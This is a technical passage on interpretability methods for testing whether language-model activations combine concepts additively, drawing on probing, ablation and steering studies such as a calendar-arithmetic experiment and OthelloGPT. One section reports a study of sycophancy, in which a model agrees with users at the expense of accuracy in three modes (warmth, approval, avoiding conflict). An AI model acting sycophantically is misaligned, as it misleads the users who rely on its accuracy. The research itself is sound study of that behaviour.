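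Training on more varied combinations helped much more. When training covered 25% to 75% of the possible combinations, a probe trained on all of them could decode the concepts perfectly, but the classifiers' own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. Above 75% coverage, accuracy passed 90% on most data sets. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test combinations to choose when to stop training.

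The results suggest that additivity and transfer improve together. One theoretical reason is that in an additive network, any three cells of a two-by-two grid determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network is additive and its concept vectors are sufficiently independent, training on two combinations per value is enough for a linear classifier to handle all the others.

### Varying one factor at a time

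Shai and colleagues compared the dimension of the whole representation with the sum of the dimensions of its parts, one for each of the five hidden processes. To find each part, they varied one process's outputs while holding the other four fixed, then subtracted the average activation. They repeated this for many settings of the other processes and counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the pooled variance.

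In the trained network, the five dimension counts added up to 14, while all the data together spanned 12 dimensions. Before training, the sum was far larger than the combined count because the processes shared most of their directions. Comparing the sum with the combined count can reject the hypothesis that the parts occupy separate directions, and it shows that they nearly do in the trained network.

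It is less useful for finding excess, because the interaction enters every part. If only the first concept varies, centring leaves α(a) + γ(a,b) rather than α(a) alone. In the raised example, each concept's part has two dimensions, so the dimensions sum to four, but the whole has only three. Two additive concepts that share a single line also produce a gap, because their dimensions sum to two and the whole has one. The gap between 14 and 12 could come from a little overlap, a little interaction, or both.

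The token embeddings in the same study provide a clearer test. Each of the 432 tokens stands for one combination of outputs from the five processes, three with three possible outputs and two with four. An additive code needs at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions for these tokens. The embeddings had about 12 non-negligible singular values, although the network had 120 dimensions available. Here, counting dimensions and testing for excess give the same result.

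### Systematic codes that are not additive

The alternative to the additive code in Shai and colleagues' experiments would also have been systematic. It represents a probability for every combination of hidden states, which takes many more dimensions than an additive code. But when the processes are independent, each of these probabilities is the product of one probability from each process, so the parts still fully determine the whole.

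Multiplying parts in this way gives a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for neural networks to represent symbolic structures. Each structure has roles, such as the squares of a game board, and fillers, such as the pieces on them. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the role's vector by every number in the filler's vector. It then adds the results for all the roles.

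Suppose the first concept has the vector (1, a) and the second has (1, b), where a and b are each 1 or −1. Multiplying them gives four numbers:

(1, b, a, ab)

The first number is the grand mean, the second and third are main effects, and the fourth is pure interaction. A third of the centred energy therefore lies outside the combined span. But the same rule generates every combination, including ones the network has never seen. The rule is also easy to reverse, because arranging the four numbers as a matrix with rows (1, b) and (a, ab), multiplying it by the second concept's vector and dividing by 2 recovers the first concept's vector, (1, a).

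This code is fully compositional, but it fails the excess test badly. It also fails cross-condition transfer, because if we train a linear decoder for a using only cases where b is 1, every case where b is −1 falls exactly on the decision boundary. A representation can therefore be compositional even if it is non-additive or fails linear transfer.

The excess can be much larger when the concepts have more values. If each combination of one concept's p values and another's q values has its own vector, and these vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the interaction's share is (p−1)(q−1)/(pq−1). For 60 words and four classes, that is 74%, the same share that an earlier section found for pure noise.

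With so many independent vectors, a tensor product code gives every combination its own direction, so it has the same geometry as a lookup table. The hypothesis becomes testable when the part vectors have fewer entries. If each word vector has 10 entries and each class vector has two, their products span at most 20 dimensions, while a lookup table for the same grid could span 239 after centring.

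*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) used this kind of restriction to study OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the whole board from its activations. Those probes use 192 separate directions, one for each pairing of a square with a state (the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or empty).

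The tensor product probe instead learns one vector for each square, one for each state, and a map that turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for square s in state c is

rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is the square's vector and f_c is the state's vector. A poor fit would reject the hypothesis that square and state vectors of the chosen lengths are enough.

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe was 99% accurate using 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with standard SVD gave only 85% accuracy, so the structure is more specific than low dimensionality alone. With 64 numbers per square, the probe could give every square its own dimension and reproduce the linear probes, so high accuracy would be little evidence of such structure.

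The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. This fell to 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with random codes for the same boards. They claim only that OthelloGPT's linear directions can be factored as tensor products, not that the model itself computes them.

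The excess test could still miss the multiplication in such a code, depending on which labels the researcher crosses. The code represents the board as a sum of products, one for each square. If the researcher crosses the state of one square with the state of another, their contributions add and there is no excess. The multiplication shows up only when we compare how the network represents the same state on different squares.

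### Probing adjective-noun phrases

Another approach is to test whether activations contain information about the meaning of a whole phrase. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this for 12 language models in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*. In one task, the model must decide whether a sentence still holds without its adjective. For example, a runner who set a new record also set a record, but someone who arrested an alleged thief may not have arrested a thief. A second task tests inferences about broader categories. For example, a small elephant is an animal but not a small animal. For both tasks, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard trained linear probes on every fifth layer to predict the correct answer.

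The probes beat a random baseline consistently across models and layers, but the models' own answers were much less consistent. On the adjective-removal task, the base version of LLaMA-2 7B scored 78.0 out of 100 and the instruction-tuned version scored 18.0. Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 77.6 to 20.9 with instruction tuning, and its larger version scored 12.6.

These probes can show that the activations contain linearly readable information about the answer, but not that the adjective and noun interact. If "alleged" blocks the inference with almost every noun, a probe can do well by detecting the adjective alone, and an additive network would pass. Testing the probe on unfamiliar adjectives would make this shortcut harder to use. The tests could also disagree in the other direction, because a network could have a large interaction that is unrelated to the inference.

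A probe can test for excess more directly if its target depends on both labels. In a two-by-two grid, the target can be whether the signs match. The cell means of an additive network form a parallelogram whose diagonals cross, so no linear probe can separate the matching cells from the others. In the raised example, the third number separates them perfectly. In the trapezoid, the diagonals still cross, so the probe fails to detect the interaction, even though it has the same energy as the one in the raised example.

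Dhar and colleagues note that probing shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The other measurements described here don't show whether the model uses the information either, unless researchers also change the activations and observe the effect.

### What each test detects

The answers below assume accurate cell means.

| Test | Interaction inside the span | Interaction outside the span | Failure on new combinations | Sensitivity to variance |
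|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess dimensions or reversed angles | No | Yes | No | None: weak and strong directions count equally |
| Energy outside A+B | No | Yes | No | High: weak directions barely count |
| Interaction share of variance | Yes | Yes, but can't tell it from interaction inside | No | High |
| Additive reconstruction | Yes | Yes, but can't tell it from interaction inside | Only if the fit leaves out some combinations | High with squared distance |
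| Cross-condition transfer | Sometimes | Only if large compared with the main effect | Yes | Moderate: depends on the size of the main effect and the noise |
| Parallelism | Usually | Yes | Indirectly | Moderate: depends on the interaction's size relative to the main effect |
| Sum of parts against the whole | Sometimes, but can't tell it from overlap | Yes, but can't tell it from overlap | No | Only through the cutoff for counting dimensions |
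| Tensor product probe | Models it as a product | Models it as a product | Only if training leaves out some combinations | Low: can read weak but reliable directions |
| Probe for a phrase's meaning | Rarely | Only if the target depends on both labels | Only if training leaves out some combinations | Low: can read weak but reliable directions |

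## Does the model use the structure outside the per-concept subspaces?

The tests so far measure activations without changing them, so they don't show whether later layers use the structure found. Two kinds of intervention, ablation and replacement, can help answer that.

Ablation subtracts one component from an activation and runs the rest of the network as usual. If accuracy falls, the network probably depended on that component. Replacement keeps the component and discards almost everything else, so if accuracy stays high, the component was enough by itself. In the invented network from the first section, "walk" as a verb had a cell mean of (6, 3, 3) and an interaction of (0, 0, −1). Ablating the interaction gives (6, 3, 4), while keeping only the interaction and the grand mean gives (4, 4, 3).

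### The calendar experiment

Arora and colleagues used both interventions on prompts about dates. In a typical prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, which is the same length of time as from May 13 to a month the model must supply. If we call the three given months A, B and C (the letters stand for months here, not subspaces), the model has to add the gap B − A to C to get the answer, July.

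The researchers ran all 1,728 combinations of three months in 10 prompt versions, which used different names, nouns and dates but had the same number of tokens. On prompts with three different months, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the correct answer first 62.2% of the time and in its top three 85.4% of the time. The main results use top-three accuracy, for which guessing would score 25%.

They then split the activation at the last token into eight terms:

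activation = μ + h(A) + h(B) + h(C) + h(A,B) + h(B,C) + h(C,A) + h(A,B,C)

The first four terms are the grand mean and the main effects. The two-way term h(A,B) is the activations averaged over C, minus the grand mean and the main effects of A and B. The three-way term h(A,B,C) is what remains of the activations after subtracting all the other terms.

The gap between the first two months, A and B, can't appear in the main effects. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is cos(b − a), where a and b are the months' angles on a circle. For any fixed A, this coordinate averages to zero over the 12 choices of B, so A has no main effect on it, and neither does B. The coordinate equals cos a cos b + sin a sin b, and each term is a function of A multiplied by a function of B. A network that only added a function of A to a function of B could store both months but not the gap between them.

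Arora and colleagues measured how closely h(A,B) follows the gap by calculating a mode fraction from its Fourier transform. This is equivalent to averaging h(A,B) over all pairs of months with the same gap, then dividing the energy of those averages by the energy of the original vectors. The fraction is 1 if h(A,B) depends only on the gap. Random vectors would score about 0.09, because patterns that depend only on the gap take up 11 of the 121 dimensions available to the interaction. For the three-way term, which could follow the answer C + B − A, random vectors would score 0.008.

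All three pairwise interactions strongly followed their own gaps. The three-way term had little structure until about layer 17 and began to follow the answer at layer 18. Its energy fraction rose sharply at the same depth, while the energy fraction of h(A,B), which had peaked at layer 15, began to fall.

| Term | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| h(A,B) | Accuracy falls most around layers 15–17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17 |
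| h(B,C) or h(C,A) | Accuracy barely changes at any layer | Accuracy falls sharply from about layer 15 |
| h(A,B,C) | Accuracy falls sharply after layer 17 | After layer 17, accuracy exceeds the unmodified model's |

The middle row shows why geometry can't establish that the model uses a structure. The gaps C − B and A − C play no direct part in the answer, and the model hardly needed the interactions that followed them. Control prompts suggest that months occurring together in a prompt can produce these orderly pairwise interactions without any calculation. When the prompt only listed three months and asked for the second, the pairwise interactions still followed the gaps, although they had little energy, and the three-way term stayed close to zero.

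Because the researchers changed only the last token, later layers can still attend to the months in the prompt and repeat some of the work. Keeping the grand mean alone therefore preserves accuracy in early layers, which makes it the right baseline for replacement. Keeping the three-way term did no better than this baseline until layer 17.

The improvement over the unmodified model surprised the researchers, who suggest that the other interactions interfere with the calculation in the last few layers. But the replacement also discards the three main effects, which might, for example, bias the model toward months already named in the prompt. Removing the main effects and the pairwise interactions separately would show which of them hurts performance.

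The three-way term depends on the earlier interaction, h(A,B). When Arora and colleagues removed h(A,B) at layer 15 and ran the remaining layers, the three-way term no longer grew at layer 18. It later regained some of its structure but little of its energy.

### Changing the gap and borrowing it from another task

Ablation shows that the model needs h(A,B), but not that the model reads the gap from it. If it does, changing the gap stored in h(A,B) should change the answer by the same amount. Arora and colleagues averaged h(A,B) over all pairs with each gap, then subtracted the average for the current gap and added the average for a gap δ months longer. With δ = 4, the answer to the example above should move from July to November.

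This change worked best between layers 15 and 17. From layer 18, the equivalent change to the three-way term worked better. These results are stronger evidence that the model uses this structure than the drop in accuracy is, because many kinds of damage could make the model answer incorrectly, but few would make it give one particular wrong month.

The researchers also moved h(A,B) from prompts about hours on a clock into prompts about months. This restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the original term, so the model represents the gap similarly in both tasks. In the Llama models, however, moving the term from hours to months improved performance, while moving it from months to hours made it worse.

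The three-way term transferred much less reliably. Transfer improved after the researchers rotated one task's 11-dimensional interaction subspace to match the other's. They found the rotation using 70% of the prompt versions and tested it on the rest. The two tasks therefore seem to hold similar structures in different directions, so comparing their subspaces alone would understate their similarity.

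The two stages occurred in the same order in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, although the change was more gradual in the Gemma models. The same may not hold for other tasks. The calendar problem has a single correct answer that requires an interaction, whereas a model could describe a person of a given race and gender without using an interaction.

Two details also limit what the ablations show. At layer 15, the h(A,B) vectors were about two to four times as long as the h(B,C) vectors in one version of the prompts, so removing h(A,B) was a larger disturbance. The researchers did not ablate random vectors of the same length for comparison, although the steering results make size an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. They also removed each interaction completely, including any part inside the span of the main effects. They showed that the model uses interactions, but they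 did not separately test the part outside that span.

### When adding a component works but removing it does not

Steering and ablation gave matching results for the months, but not in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, told the model Gemma-2-9B-it to play one of three agreeable characters or a neutral one in 948 situations. One character agrees out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. These three modes of sycophancy are values of a single concept, so the study does not test excess, but it shows how hard it can be to establish that a model uses a structure.

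Linear probes identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 onward. A second language model that saw only the replies picked the right character out of five 57.8% of the time. Probes still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 when the situation alone suggested the mode, without the different instructions that might have made their task easy.

For each mode, the researchers subtracted the neutral activation for the same situation and found the strongest directions in the differences. They then added the average difference along eight of these directions to neutral activations and measured how much of the mode's behavior appeared. In a separate test, they deleted 32 directions from activations produced in character. They scored the deletion by how much it changed the next-token probabilities:

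(change from deletion − change from deleting random directions) / (change from zeroing the layer − change from deleting random directions)

They measured change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

| Reason for agreeing | Recovered by adding, layer 18 | Standard deviation | Deletion score, layer 18 | Highest deletion score at any layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
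| Warmth | 0.86 | 2.30 | 0.001 | 0.063 |
| Approval | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.40 | 2.32 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Another method of choosing the directions raised the approval score to 0.068. Given the large standard deviations, adding the directions had a consistent effect only for the approval mode.

Jain and colleagues attribute the contrast to redundancy. Suppose two directions each carry the same signal, and the behavior is their sum, capped at 1. Both directions and the behavior are at 1 in character and at 0 in the neutral state. Raising one direction to 1 in the neutral state produces the full behavior, so adding it scores 1. Deleting that direction in character leaves the other at 1, which is enough to keep the behavior at 1, so deletion scores 0 even though the model uses both directions.

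The second copy could be in a different activation. After the researchers deleted the ten strongest directions at layer 18, a probe could still distinguish the characters from the neutral one, but its accuracy on the three modes averaged 33.5%, about chance. Little linearly readable information about the mode was therefore left at the last token, the only one the deletion affected. But the instructions describing the character were still in the prompt, so later layers could have read them again.

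Experiments on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, give mixed evidence on whether heads back each other up. If they do, removing two together should do more damage than the sum of removing each separately. Removing six important heads at once did only 17% to 24% as much damage as the sum, which suggests that their effects partly cancel. With ten heads, the joint damage was 1.27 times the sum for the conflict mode and 1.48 times for the approval mode, as expected with backup, but close to the sum for warmth. The higher ratios are still ambiguous because damage was measured by KL divergence, which can grow faster than the underlying change in the model's scores.

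The small effect of deletion may also be due to the scoring. At layer 40, near the end of the network, next-token predictions for the three characters differed from the neutral predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.05 to 0.11. The head experiments imply that zeroing a layer causes a divergence of roughly 1.6 to 3.6. Relative to that, fully restoring the neutral prediction would score only about 0.01 to 0.07, close to the highest scores the researchers found. The first word of a reply may depend little on the mode. Scoring whole replies after deletion, and comparing the results with the largest effect deletion could have, would help show whether the small effect comes from redundancy or an insensitive measure.

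### Predicting errors from angles

If a network uses its geometry, we might be able to predict its mistakes without intervening on it. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models more often fail to combine concepts whose directions are close together. One test used two-step questions such as "When was the author of *1984* born?" They kept only the questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, then measured the angle between the activations for the two steps. This measurement didn't require the activation for the combined question.

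Their measure, called compositional interference, is

CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where a₁ to aₙ are the directions that represent the concepts. With two directions, it is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. The reasoning is that a noisy network will confuse two signals more easily if they lie along similar directions.

The correlations between interference and correct answers were in the predicted direction, but weak for individual questions:

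| Task | Correlation with being correct |
|---|---|
| Two-step questions, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.21 |
| Facts in 10 languages, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 (Chinese) to −0.29 (Dutch) |
| Artificial commands, small transformers | −0.04 to −0.28 |

A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variance in whether an answer is correct. The relationship looks much stronger when the researchers average over questions and compare categories of two-step questions. The correlation was then −0.61 in Llama-3.2-3B, but it was weaker and not statistically significant in OLMo-7B (−0.36) and Qwen2.5-14B (−0.25). Interference is therefore more useful for choosing which questions to check first than for predicting whether a particular answer is correct.

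The result also depends on the choice of centre. For two-step questions, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activation of each broad group of prompts. Without this step, the correlation was +0.18 instead of −0.21. The groups differed in both typical angle and difficulty, which hid the pattern within each group.

For the artificial commands, where the researchers knew all the training data, interference was a better predictor of errors in 11 of 13 settings than the frequency of the concepts or how often they occurred together. They couldn't make this comparison for the large models. Two concepts with similar directions may also be hard to combine for some other reason, and nobody changed the angles between the directions to see whether accuracy changed too.

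Interference measures overlap, not excess, so these results don't conflict with the calendar experiment. Keeping two inputs in separate directions may help a network read them accurately, but calculating the answer from them may still require an interaction.

### Interactions that arise later in the network

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how features interact in their effect on a model's output. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features from a sparse autoencoder, each of which adds its own vector to the activation. They removed different subsets of these features and recorded the effect on a score such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They fitted an additive model to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128. Their main measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the share of variation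 in the score that the additive model does not explain.

Across 18 combinations of model and behavior, the median residual ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. The features' individual effects therefore predicted most of the behavior, and the pairwise terms accounted for much of the rest.

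These interactions don't show that the activations contain any excess, because the intervention only adds and subtracts fixed vectors and so changes the activation additively by design. Ma and colleagues prove that the residual would be zero if the rest of the network were linear apart from a constant, so any residual must come from the later layers or the output score. Consistent with this, the residual was usually larger when more layers remained after the intervention. For a simple copying task in Mistral-7B, it fell from 17.7% at layer 8 to 2.0% at layer 24.

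The residual also depends on how we divide the activation. The researchers rotated each set of 16 vectors within its span, keeping the sum of the vectors the same. The rotated vectors had a larger residual in all 18 cases. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the residual rose from 2.2% to 12.0%. We therefore can't predict how the effects of a set of features will combine from the subspace they occupy alone.

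Larger changes may produce more interactions, since removing only half of each feature's contribution reduced the residual in eight of nine settings. In a separate experiment, the researchers added 16 steering directions in different combinations, each at its own layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and measured accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. Testing steering directions one at a time could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of their combined effect.

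### Intervening on the excess itself

None of these four studies removed only the part of an interaction that lies outside the combined span. A researcher could do this for a grid of words and grammatical classes by estimating the interaction and the combined span from one set of sentences, then subtracting the outside part from activations for new sentences. Removing the inside part in a separate run would show whether the two parts have different effects. As in the excess test, the combined span must contain all the main-effect directions, or the intervention may remove part of a main effect.

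The experiment also needs a control for the size of the change. Deleting a random direction is a weak control because it usually removes very little of the activation. A fairer one subtracts a random vector of the same length as the excess vector, drawn from directions along which activations normally vary. Another control replaces each cell's excess vector with one from a different cell, which keeps the same directions and similar lengths but breaks the link to the combination. The model's errors should then shift toward what the new vector represents, as they did when Arora and colleagues changed the gap between months.

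Deletion can also push activations off their usual distribution. In the invented network, the third number of every cell mean is 3 or 5. Removing the interaction changes it to 4, which no cell mean has. Later layers may respond badly to this unusual value even if they don't normally use that number. Swapping in a value from another cell reduces this problem, though the resulting combination of values may still be unusual. Removing the excess gradually also helps, because a steady decline in accuracy is easier to attribute to lost information than a sudden collapse when the excess is removed completely. The researcher should also check whether the next normalization step rescales the altered activation, since that would change the main effects too.

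The choice of output to measure matters as much as the choice of vector. If the excess carries information about the combination of labels, removing it should harm answers that depend on both labels and have little effect on answers that depend on only one. Harm to both kinds of answer would suggest that the removal disrupts the model more generally.

If accuracy doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the information or may recover it from earlier tokens. The researcher can repeat the removal at every relevant token and in several successive layers, then recalculate the interaction in later layers to see whether it has returned. There is good evidence that the model doesn't need the interaction for that task only if it stays absent and the model still answers correctly.
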